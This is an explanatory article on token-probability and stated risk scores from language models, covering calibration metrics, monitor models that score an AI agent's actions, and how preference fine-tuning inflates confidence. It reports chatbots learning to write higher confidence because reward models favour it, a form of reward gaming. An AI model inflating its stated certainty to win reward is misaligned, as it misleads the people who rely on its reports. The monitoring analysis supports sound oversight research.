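# Token-Probability and Verbalized Risk Scores from Language Models

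## Two ways to get a risk score from a language model

A risk score is a number that expresses how likely a bad outcome is, or how bad it would be. Banks and hospitals have long computed such scores with statistical models fitted to past records. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can score almost any case that can be described in text, without anyone having to fit a new statistical model first. The case might be a survey record, a patient's notes, a message that may break a website's rules, or a command that an AI agent (a language model that uses software tools) is about to run.

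A developer can get a risk score from a language model in two ways. The first is to pose a question with fixed answers, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and read the probability that the model assigns to each answer word, which gives a token score. The second is to ask the model for a number and use what it writes, for example "85". This is a stated score, which most papers call verbalized confidence. The two scores can differ widely for the same case, and the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant changes both.

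Researchers disagree about which kind of score is better. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that chatbots' stated confidence usually matched their accuracy more closely than their underlying probabilities did. A year later, Ni and colleagues found that token scores were better on less common questions, according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026). Some of this disagreement arises because researchers use "score" for several different quantities and judge "better" by several different tests.

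### Reading a score from token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. To generate text, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a longer phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For example, if "not" has probability 0.3, and "safe" has probability 0.8 after "not", then "not safe" has probability 0.24.

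Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that token probabilities exist for every output, whereas any other sign of confidence needs a special prompt or some interpretation. Some companies, however, do not release these probabilities for their models. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) objected in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that the probabilities describe uncertainty over how to word a claim, while people care about whether the claim is true. If a true claim has fifty natural paraphrases, each may get a low probability.

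One way around this is to ask a second question whose answer is a single word. In an example from Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 answers "897" when asked what 952 minus 55 is. One can read the probability of "897" itself, or add a line asking whether that answer is true or false and read the probability of the token "True". With the second method, the wording of the original answer matters much less, because the model only has to choose between two labels.

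A token score for risk uses the same device. The prompt describes the case, asks for a verdict and stops exactly where the verdict would begin. The words that stand for the possible verdicts are the label tokens, and the score is

P(unsafe) / (P(safe) + P(unsafe)).

Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for screening chatbot conversations, is a typical case. Its prompt (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*) has four parts: the task (judge the user's message or the chatbot's reply), a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. Both words are single tokens for this model, so the risk score can be read from the token probabilities at the first position alone.

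This division is called renormalization. The model gives each token a raw value, or logit, z, and the token's probability is proportional to e^z. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, write the token score as e^z for one label divided by the sum of e^z over all the labels, which is equivalent to dividing the probabilities. The score depends only on the ratio between the label probabilities. A model that gives "unsafe" 0.40 and "safe" 0.18 gets the same score as one that gives them 0.040 and 0.018, although the second model has put 94% of its probability on other continuations, perhaps a refusal to answer.

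The details of the calculation vary. IBM's Granite Guardian, another screening model, asks for "Yes" or "No". *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes taking the 20 most likely tokens, ignoring capitals and spaces, and adding up the probabilities of all tokens containing "yes" and, separately, all those containing "no". The "yes" total is then divided by the sum of the two totals. This method includes the probability of spelling variants, but it also counts tokens such as "not" and "now" as "no". In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) used the letters of a multiple-choice question as labels and computed P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)). Because language models tend to favour certain positions in a list of options, the researchers posed each question with the options in both orders and averaged the two scores.

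### Asking for the number

For a stated score, the prompt specifies a scale. Cruz and colleagues asked for the probability that a person's yearly income is above $50,000, with an answer "between 0 and 1". They started the answer with "0." and then took the most likely numeric token twice in a row. This score also comes from token probabilities, but it keeps only the most likely token at each step. If a model gives "85" a probability of 0.30 and "60" a probability of 0.28, the stated score is 85, with no indication that 60 was almost as likely.

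Researchers have asked models to state their confidence in several ways. Tian and colleagues asked for the answer and the confidence together in a one-stage version, and for the confidence in a second round in a two-stage version. They also asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the guess with the highest probability. In another version, the model chose from phrases running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". The researchers converted each phrase to a number using either a survey of 123 people or how often the model had been right on other questions when it chose that phrase. Lin and colleagues, who introduced the term "verbalized probability", had each of five words represent an interval of width 0.2, so that "medium" became 0.5.

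A program then has to find the number in the reply, and this step fails surprisingly often. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked small open models for a decimal between 0 and 1 and, as a check, for a percentage. With one wording of the task, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in only 0.2% of its replies on a set of film-review sentences. With three other wordings, it met the paper's threshold of 80% readable replies in 12 of 15 combinations of dataset and wording. An average over all the wordings would have looked acceptable despite the failure with the first.

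How researchers handle unreadable replies can reverse a result. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares the two kinds of score on exam questions in African languages. When unreadable replies were counted as wrong, the prompt that asked for a stated confidence produced less accurate answers than the prompt used for token probabilities. On the questions where both prompts produced a readable answer, the stated-confidence prompt was slightly more accurate. The two prompts also produced the same answer on only 73% of the questions, so the two confidence scores often referred to different answers. A direct question about risk avoids this mismatch because both scores refer to the event named in the prompt.

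### One action, two scores

Suppose an agent tidying a server proposes to delete a backup folder, and a second model, acting as a monitor, must label the proposal "safe" or "unsafe". The monitor gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.40 and "safe" 0.18. The remaining 0.42 goes to other tokens, such as "Unsafe" with a capital, "The" or a line break. The token score is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.18) = 0.69. When the developer asks the same monitor to rate the risk from 0 to 100, it writes 85, a stated score of 0.85.

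It takes many actions to test which score is more accurate, because a single deletion either does harm or doesn't. Suppose the developer collects 100 actions that all received this same pair of scores, lets them run in a setting where mistakes are tolerable, and counts 20 that cause harm. The frequency of harm is 0.20, so the token score is too high by 0.49 and the stated score by 0.65. The token score is closer, but it is still more than three times the real frequency.

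The plain probability of "unsafe", 0.40, would have missed by only 0.20, but that is luck. It is low partly because the monitor put so much probability on tokens that are not labels. If one of those tokens were "Unsafe", with a capital U and a probability of 0.25, the method of *Granite Guardian* would count it as "unsafe" too, and the token score would rise to 0.65 / 0.83 = 0.78, even though the monitor and its token probabilities for the folder would be the same.

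### What the number is about

A figure such as 0.69 or 85 can describe four different things, and each calls for a different check.

| What the number describes | For the backup folder | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The next word | "unsafe" follows with probability 0.40 | How often the word follows in text like this |
| Confidence in a classification | "unsafe" is the right label with probability 0.69 | The share of such verdicts that agree with the label |
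| Probability of harm | The deletion destroys something needed with probability 0.20 | The share of such deletions that do |
| Severity of harm | 8 out of 10 if this was the only copy | The size of the loss |

A token probability is the probability a language model assigns to a possible next token. It can be used as a confidence or risk score only because of how the developer sets up the question, and the resulting score is not guaranteed to be valid.

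Confidence and risk are easy to confuse because they are equal when the verdict is "unsafe". An "unsafe" verdict with confidence 0.90 means a risk of 0.90. A "safe" verdict with the same confidence means a risk of 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, because the probabilities of the two labels sum to 1. Sorting cases by confidence would therefore put the most harmless cases next to the most dangerous ones.

A calibration error can look smaller when it is measured on confidence in the predicted label instead of on the risk score. Liu and colleagues, like most researchers on classifiers, measure it on confidence. If 100 cases have a risk score of 0.10 and 20 of them are unsafe, and another 100 have a risk score of 0.90 and all of them are unsafe, the risk scores in both groups are too low by 0.10. Confidence in the predicted label is 0.90 for all 200 cases, and 180 of the labels, or 90%, are correct. The errors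 cancel because confidence is too high for the cases labeled safe and too low for those labeled unsafe.

Subtracting a token score over two labels from 1 gives the other label's score, because the division makes the two scores add up to 1. Stated scores need not add up to 1. A model that writes "90% confident that this is safe" may well write 30 when a separate prompt asks for the percentage risk of harm. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measured a related inconsistency. They drew 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions from one model and had it rate every answer. Since only one of the different answers to a question can be right, their confidences should add up to 1. But the model gave near-certain confidence to several incompatible answers, so the total differed from 1 by an average of 5.1 with stated scores and 4.1 with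 token scores, which were computed separately for each answer as P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

The probability of harm is the probability of an event. *ProbGuard* (2026) gives an unusually explicit definition of this risk when a chatbot has written only the start of a reply. It is the probability that the text will turn out unsafe if the chatbot continues. The method estimates this by sampling continuations. If 3 of 10 continuations from the same opening were unsafe, the estimate would be 0.3. The uncertainty is about what the chatbot will write next, so it remains even if a judge labels every finished text correctly.

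Severity is how much harm an outcome would cause. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), language models grade the work of coding agents from 1, no issue, to 10, catastrophic and irreversible harm to an organisation. An 8 on this scale does not mean an 80% chance of harm. The paper uses grades instead of a safe-or-dangerous verdict partly so that users can set their own threshold, for instance by having a person review everything graded 7 or higher. A 2% chance of losing a company's only customer records deserves more attention than a 90% chance of losing a temporary file, because the loss would be so much more severe. A prompt that just asks a model to "rate the risk from 0 to 100" doesn't specify severity or probability, so an answer of "85" could mean either.

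### Calibration and the other tests

A score is calibrated if, among the cases with score r, a fraction r turn out positive. In the backup example, 69 of the 100 actions would have to result in harm for the token score to be calibrated, and 85 for the stated score.

Matta and colleagues stress that a score's calibration depends on the population it is measured on. Suppose a monitor gives each of 100 deletions a risk score of 0.20, and 20 of them do harm. The score is perfectly calibrated across all 100. If 50 of the deletions were on live servers and caused all 20 accidents, the score was too low for those 50, where the harm rate was 0.40, and too high for the other 50, where it was zero. A calibrated score can also contain no information about individual cases. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help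 anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

For example, suppose three monitors score ten proposed actions, two of which are harmful. Monitor A gives 0.9 to the two harmful actions and 0.6 to the eight harmless ones. Monitor B gives 0.2 to all ten. Monitor C gives 0.5 to the two harmful actions and two of the harmless ones, and 0 to the other six.

| | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
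|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Monitor B | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Monitor C | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between score and frequency. One sorts the cases into groups with similar scores, takes the difference between the average score and the observed frequency in each group, and weights it by the group's share of all cases:

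ECE = sum over groups of (cases in group / all cases) × |observed frequency − average score|.

For monitor A, the group at 0.9 holds two of the ten cases, both harmful, so it contributes 0.2 × |1 − 0.9| = 0.02. The group at 0.6 holds the other eight cases, none harmful, so it contributes 0.8 × |0 − 0.6| = 0.48, for a total of 0.50. Monitors B and C have no gap between the score and the rate of harm in any group.

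Papers calculate ECE in different ways. Cruz and colleagues use ten groups of equal width and Lin and colleagues use groups with equal numbers of cases, while Tian and colleagues square the gaps. ECE values from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that authors rarely justify their grouping. ECE also depends on how the token score is defined. When Karmakar and Chatterjee changed only how they normalized the label probabilities, the ECE for a given model, dataset and prompt moved by 0.149 on average, which is as large as many of the differences that papers report between methods.

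The Brier score doesn't require grouping the scores. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with harm counted as 1 and no harm as 0. For monitor A that is (2 × 0.1² + 8 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.29. Reporting the true frequency gives the lowest Brier score on average, which makes it a proper scoring rule. In the backup example, with harm in 20 of 100 actions, a score of 0.20 for each action would give a Brier score of 0.16. The token score of 0.69 gives 0.40 and the stated score of 0.85 gives 0.58. The excess over 0.16 is exactly the square of each score's gap, 0.49² and 0.65². The 0.16 remains because the actions looked alike to the monitor but had different outcomes, so a Brier score above zero doesn't prove bad calibration.

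AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Two harmful and eight harmless actions make 16 harmful-harmless pairs. Monitor A orders all 16 correctly and scores 1.00. Monitor B ties on all 16 and scores 0.50, the same as guessing. Monitor C orders 12 correctly and ties on 4, so it scores 14/16, or 0.88.

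Monitor A shows that a score can rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated. A rule that blocks everything above 0.5 would stop all ten actions. AUROC doesn't detect this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 0.3 from every score would leave it at 1.00. Bad calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Given enough past cases, a developer can learn that actions this monitor scores at 0.6 are almost never harmful, and relabel the score accordingly. Relabelling can't help monitor B, because it gives harmful and harmless actions the same score. The "AUC" that Tian and colleagues report is different from AUROC; it measures how accurate a model is when it may skip the questions it is least sure of.

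When harm is rare and false alarms must be kept few, only the top of the ranking matters. Recall at 1% false positives measures this part: it is the share of harmful cases flagged when the threshold is set to flag at most 1% of harmless ones. With 1,000 harmless and 50 harmful actions, the threshold may let through 10 false alarms; if 30 of the harmful actions lie above it, recall is 60%. The Granite Guardian paper reports recall at false-positive rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. AUROC can be high even when recall at 1% false positives is very low. If all 50 harmful actions scored above 900 of the harmless ones and below the other 100, AUROC would be 0.90, but the monitor would catch none of the harmful actions at 1% false positives.

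Developers publish few of these figures for the best-known models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All of the reports gave results on capabilities and safety, but none gave results on calibration.

### What happened, and what somebody judged

All these tests compare a score with a label that is treated as the truth. Some labels are observed outcomes, which record what happened, such as that a patient died or a file was gone. Others are annotated labels, which a person or a model assigned after looking at the case.

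Cruz and colleagues take their labels from observed outcomes, using incomes recorded in a US Census Bureau survey of 3.2 million people. Two people with the same age, schooling and occupation may have incomes on different sides of $50,000, so even the best possible predictor must give many scores in the middle of the range. By contrast, each question in most exam-style tests has one right answer, so a model that knows the material is calibrated when it is nearly certain every time.

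Research on unsafe text relies mostly on annotated labels. Meta's in-house red team, which probes its systems for weaknesses, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses for Llama Guard. For *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), at least two people labelled each Taiwanese message and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers left out messages labelled "Not Sure", which is sensible for building a clean training set but removes the cases for which a score of 0.5 would have been right. *TWGuard* also notes that a question about same-sex marriage may call for different labels in Singapore and Taiwan, so the correct label depends partly on who is asked.

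Models can also serve as annotators. Apollo Research planted failures in records of coding sessions, and a panel of models that had been told about them set the reference severity. When the team compared the results with its own intuitions by hand, it agreed in 99 of 100 cases. It still warns that a monitor scores well by agreeing with the panel, even when the panel is wrong. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) instead uses a program to grade each episode from what the agent did, then compares the grades of three language models with the program's. People still had to write the program's rules for which actions are worse than others.

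Only observed outcomes can show whether a score is calibrated against harm. Careful annotators could reasonably label all 100 deletions in the earlier example unsafe, because nobody should delete backups without asking. A monitor that scored each deletion 1.0 would then be perfectly calibrated against their labels, but its scores would be 0.80 too high as probabilities of harm, since only 20 of the deletions caused harm. The annotators would not be mistaken, because they were judging whether the action was acceptable. A score fitted to their labels predicts how annotators will judge an action.

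That may be enough for a filter that enforces a written policy, but it isn't enough for a decision that weighs the chance of damage against the disruption of stopping work. The records that would help are hard to collect because, when the monitor blocks an action, nobody can observe what the action would have done.

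## Question answering before and after preference fine-tuning

Most early research on the two scores used exam and trivia questions because each has a known answer, which avoids the problem of missing outcomes, and a wrong answer does no harm. The score in these experiments is the model's confidence in its answer.

Developers usually build a chatbot by training a base model to predict text, training it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then applying preference fine-tuning. In the best-known form of preference fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot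 on the compared pairs without a separate reward model.

### Calibrated base models, overconfident chatbots

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models, which ranged from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They posed multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read the probability the model assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tasks, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. It did not noticeably correlate with accuracy across the tasks of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, so a model could be weak at a subject and still give probabilities that matched its success rate.

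These results depended on the format. The prompt had to list the options before the model chose one, because otherwise paraphrases of the same answer would split its probability. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

The same researchers briefly looked at versions of these models after RLHF and found the token scores miscalibrated. They removed most of the error by dividing every logit by a constant, the temperature, before turning the logits into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. At 2.5, the value they used, label probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.86 and 0.14. Temperature never changes which label is most probable, so the correction worked because the RLHF models' probabilities still contained useful information.

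OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the problem widely known with plots showing that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after RLHF than before. Tian and colleagues found the same change between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B, both of which Meta had released. The loss of calibration varies between chatbots. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used practice material for the US medical licensing exam and measured the probability each model gave its chosen option. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93% of the time, while answers with a similar probability from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were correct only 55% of the time.

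### Asking the chatbot instead

If RLHF distorts token probabilities, a developer might do better to ask the chatbot how sure it is. Tian and colleagues tested this on five chatbots. Most of the companies behind them did not release token probabilities, so the researchers estimated an answer's probability by asking each question ten times. A language model grouped replies that meant the same thing, and the score was the share of replies in the largest group. If seven of ten replies named the same city, the score was 0.7.

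The table gives the calibration error of this sampled share first, then that of the stated score when the chatbot listed four guesses and a probability for each. TriviaQA contains quiz questions and SciQ contains science exam questions.

| Chatbot | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.198 |
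| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.231 |

The stated score had the lower error in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Its advantage was smaller when the chatbot gave only one guess, and for Claude 1 on SciQ its error was higher than the sampled share's (0.265 against 0.216). Asking the chatbot to reason step by step first did not help. To test whether the sampled shares only needed rescaling, the researchers also fitted a temperature to both scores. GPT-4's error on SciQ was then 0.165 for the sampled share and 0.059 for the stated score.

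The paper calls the results for Llama-2-70B-Chat mixed, although the model's stated scores look clearly successful in this table. On TriviaQA, the stated scores had a worse Brier score than the sampled share after temperature scaling (0.182 against 0.156) and were worse at picking out the questions to skip. They were closer to the model's accuracy on average but less useful for identifying which answers were wrong.

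The sampled share is also a rough substitute for a token score. With ten replies, it can change only in steps of 0.1, although using 20 replies made no meaningful difference for GPT-3.5. For the Claude models, the researchers kept the default setting, which samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold 70% of the probability. A first token with a probability of 0.75 would therefore begin all ten replies, making the model appear certain. The experiment compared stated scores with the shares a customer could measure in 2023 by sampling replies, and it did not test how stated scores compare with the exact probabilities.

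### Why rewards make token scores extreme

When developers train a model to predict text, they use log loss. The penalty for each token is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that many questions look alike to the model and that answer A is correct in a fraction p of them. If the model gives A the probability q every time, the average penalty is

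−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = p. With p = 0.60, a probability of 0.60 costs 0.67 on average and a probability of 0.92 costs 1.06. Log loss is thus a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, and training on it pushes the model's probabilities towards the true frequencies.

Supervised fine-tuning also uses log loss, so it should do less damage to calibration than preference fine-tuning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this on the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Learning to follow instructions therefore can't fully explain the miscalibration, since the supervised version had learned that too.

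Rewards create a different incentive. Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one receives 0. On questions where A is correct 60% of the time, a model that answers A with probability q receives an average reward of 0.60q + 0.40(1 − q) = 0.40 + 0.20q. This is highest at q = 1, so the model does best by always answering A, just as a student who loses nothing for wrong answers does best by always marking the more likely option.

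Developers limit this effect with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, called the reference model. The training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π(y) is the new model's probability for answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the new model's answers, and it is zero only when the two models agree. The best solution is

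π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this solution π\*. Substituting it turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π = π\*.

This example uses a calibrated reference model, two possible labels and β = 0.1. The model can't distinguish the lookalike questions, so training depends on the average reward for each label, which is 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. The reference model's odds for A are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. Training multiplies them by exp((0.60 − 0.40)/0.1), or about 7.4, which gives odds of 11.1 and a probability of 0.92. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points and adds the corresponding result for DPO.

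| Reference score, equal to the true frequency | After reward training, β = 0.1 | After DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

The questions in the second row still have answer A only 60% of the time, so a score of 0.92 overstates the model's accuracy by 0.32. But the order of the rows survives. In general, the new log-odds are

log(p/(1 − p)) + (2p − 1)/β,

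and both terms grow with p. This also explains why a single temperature can repair much of the damage. Near p = 0.5, reward training with β = 0.1 multiplies the log-odds by about 6, so a temperature of 6 turns 0.92 back into 0.60. The repair is imperfect further out, where a question that started at 0.90 returns to only 0.85.

The calculation assumes that the reference model is calibrated, that the reward is right on average, and that training runs until it reaches the optimum, although developers usually stop earlier. It also assumes that the model treats all questions with the same p alike. If the model can memorize the answer to each training question, the reward gap is 1 instead of 0.20, and the odds of the correct label grow by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. Real reward models also score whole replies, including their tone and length, and not only whether a label is correct.

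Errors in the reward that are spread randomly over all questions preserve the order of the scores, but errors that recur on one kind of question can change it. If the reward is reversed at random in 20% of all cases, the reward gap for p = 0.60 shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12 and the final score is 0.83 instead of 0.92. Every other score also becomes less extreme. Recurring errors are worse because dividing by β magnifies them tenfold. Suppose the reward gap is 0.15 too small for a question at p = 0.60 and 0.15 too large for one at p = 0.55. After training, the first scores 0.71 and the second 0.94, and changing the temperature cannot restore their original order.

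Matta and colleagues may have observed such a loss of order, though they tested only 200 questions. They compared Llama-3.1-70B with Nvidia's Nemotron version, which differs only by RLHF, and scored each answer by how many of 16 sampled answers agreed with it. After RLHF, the calibration error fell slightly, from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones dropped from 0.591 to 0.498, no better than guessing.

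DPO has no explicit reward, but its loss,

−log σ(β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]),

treats β log(π/π_ref) as one. Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the difference into a probability. If the correct label is always the preferred one, A wins in a fraction p of the lookalike pairs. The loss is then lowest when the implied rewards of the two labels differ by log(p/(1 − p)). This multiplies the reference model's log-odds by 1 + 1/β, or 11 for β = 0.1, which gives the last column of the table. If A wins every comparison, there is no stopping point at all, because a wider gap always lowers the loss further.

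Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) discuss this as "preference collapse" in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers, the trained model gives that answer far more than 60% of the probability it assigns to the pair. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model concentrates probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. Cruz and colleagues saw a similar polarization in predictions of people's incomes.

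### Three kinds of training on the same data

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared training methods directly at Amazon, using three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. One copy received supervised fine-tuning, one DPO, and one GRPO, a relative of PPO, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. All three trained for 1,600 steps on data built from the same 35,000 samples. For multiple-choice tasks, the researchers measured confidence as the renormalized probability of the chosen label. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the renormalized probability of "Yes".

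| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

These are averages over seven tasks. The paper's abstract says that GRPO and DPO made the scores less reliable, but both reduced the calibration error, and only DPO lowered AUROC. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was poorly calibrated. Further reward training left most of that miscalibration in place, while supervised training removed it. The experiment therefore doesn't show what reward training does to a calibrated model. The researchers attribute the lower error after GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy, since most scores were still close to 1 and each additional correct answer narrowed the gap between the scores and accuracy.

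The detailed results closely match the calculation above. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the researchers sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. The starting model's average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the groups, but accuracy rose steadily across those nine, from 65% to 99.7%. Its confidence scores still ranked the answers, through differences too small to show after rounding, but they did not match how often the answers were correct. After supervised training, the second-lowest group had an average confidence of 0.755 and an accuracy of 75%. After DPO, part of the ranking was lost too, as accuracy in the top seven groups stayed between 93% and 96% without rising.

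A confidence threshold is harder to use when a model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right. Xie, Liu and Yao built a system that looks up documents when the model's confidence in a trivia answer falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased lookups from 25% to 31% of questions with the starting model, and from 2% to 84% with the supervised version. The supervised version therefore gave a developer much more control over how often the system looked up documents. At a threshold of 0.7, it looked them up for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking them up every time.

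### Repairing the token score

A developer who can't redo the preference fine-tuning can rescale the scores afterwards. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method trained to predict a separate temperature for each token, since one temperature may not suit every kind of text. The method improved calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks, without undoing the performance gains from RLHF.

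Xiao and colleagues instead changed the model. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning further trains a preference-tuned chatbot on 3,000 exam questions, with log loss on the correct letter. This is ordinary supervised training, applied at the position where the token score is read. They tested it on four open models, three trained with DPO and one with RLHF. On new questions from the same sources, the original models had calibration errors between 0.142 and 0.201. A fitted temperature reduced the error to between 0.060 and 0.113. Calibration-aware fine-tuning reduced it to between 0.024 and 0.065, with slightly higher accuracy. In comparisons of general answers, the models did about as well as before.

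The ranking of the two repairs was less consistent on ARC-Challenge, a science test that the researchers had not used for training. For Olmo 2-7B, fine-tuning reduced the error from 0.133 to 0.023, while adjusting the temperature reduced it only to 0.116. For Vicuna-7B, adjusting the temperature gave an error of 0.022, compared with 0.033 for fine-tuning.

A second version of the method, which aimed for higher accuracy, brought back some of the overconfidence. It also trained the models to predict the text of the questions and added a penalty for calibration error. For the DPO model Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, accuracy on familiar subjects rose from 62% to 83%, but the calibration error was 0.090, compared with 0.024 for the simpler version. Training on the questions without the penalty reached 90% accuracy with poor calibration. Training on the penalty alone gave almost perfect calibration, but accuracy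 was 25%, the same as random guessing with four options. The researchers propose that every model has an accuracy level beyond which perfect calibration is impossible, but they cannot yet calculate that level.

Xiao and colleagues describe poor calibration after preference fine-tuning as universal, but they chose their four models for being badly calibrated and left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B partly because it did decently in their tests. Xie, Liu and Yao also found large differences among released chatbots. GLM-4-9B had a calibration error below 0.04 on three of four multiple-choice tasks, while Gemma-3-4B's error ranged from 0.15 to 0.36 across the four. A developer has to measure the chosen model's calibration, because preference fine-tuning alone doesn't determine how far off its scores are.

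### Why stated scores rise

The derivation above applies to the probabilities of answers, not to the number a chatbot writes when asked how sure it is. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined reward models as a possible cause of overconfidence in those numbers. They first compared two models before and after preference fine-tuning, one tuned with PPO and the other with DPO. Each version answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings varied more before preference fine-tuning and clustered at the top of the scale afterwards.

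They then tested what the reward models prefer. RewardBench is a dataset of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). The researchers added an instruction explaining the confidence scale and attached a random rating to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They compared four conditions:

- the original pairs without ratings;
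- the chosen answer with low confidence against the rejected answer with high confidence;
- the chosen answer with high confidence against the same answer with low confidence;
- the rejected answer with high confidence against the same answer with low confidence.

The reward models mostly picked the better answer when the answers had no confidence ratings. They picked the worse answer much more often when it had the higher rating, even though the ratings were random and carried no information about quality. When two answers were identical except for the rating, the models consistently favoured the one with high confidence, even for rejected answers. A DPO model had the same bias when its implied rewards were used to score answers.

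A chatbot trained against such a reward model can earn more simply by writing a higher number. The researchers proposed two remedies. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training on the pairs with ratings, so that it prefers high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and corrects its output. It removes the stated confidence from the reply, computes the reward r̂ for the answer alone, and then uses

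r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − recent average reward) × (s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that earns 1 more than the average gains 0.8 if the chatbot stated 0.9, and an answer that earns 1 less loses 0.8.

The table gives Llama3-8B's results on CommonsenseQA when it answered directly. For the third row, training used prompts that included a request for confidence but kept the biased reward model.

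| Training | Accuracy | ECE of the stated score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

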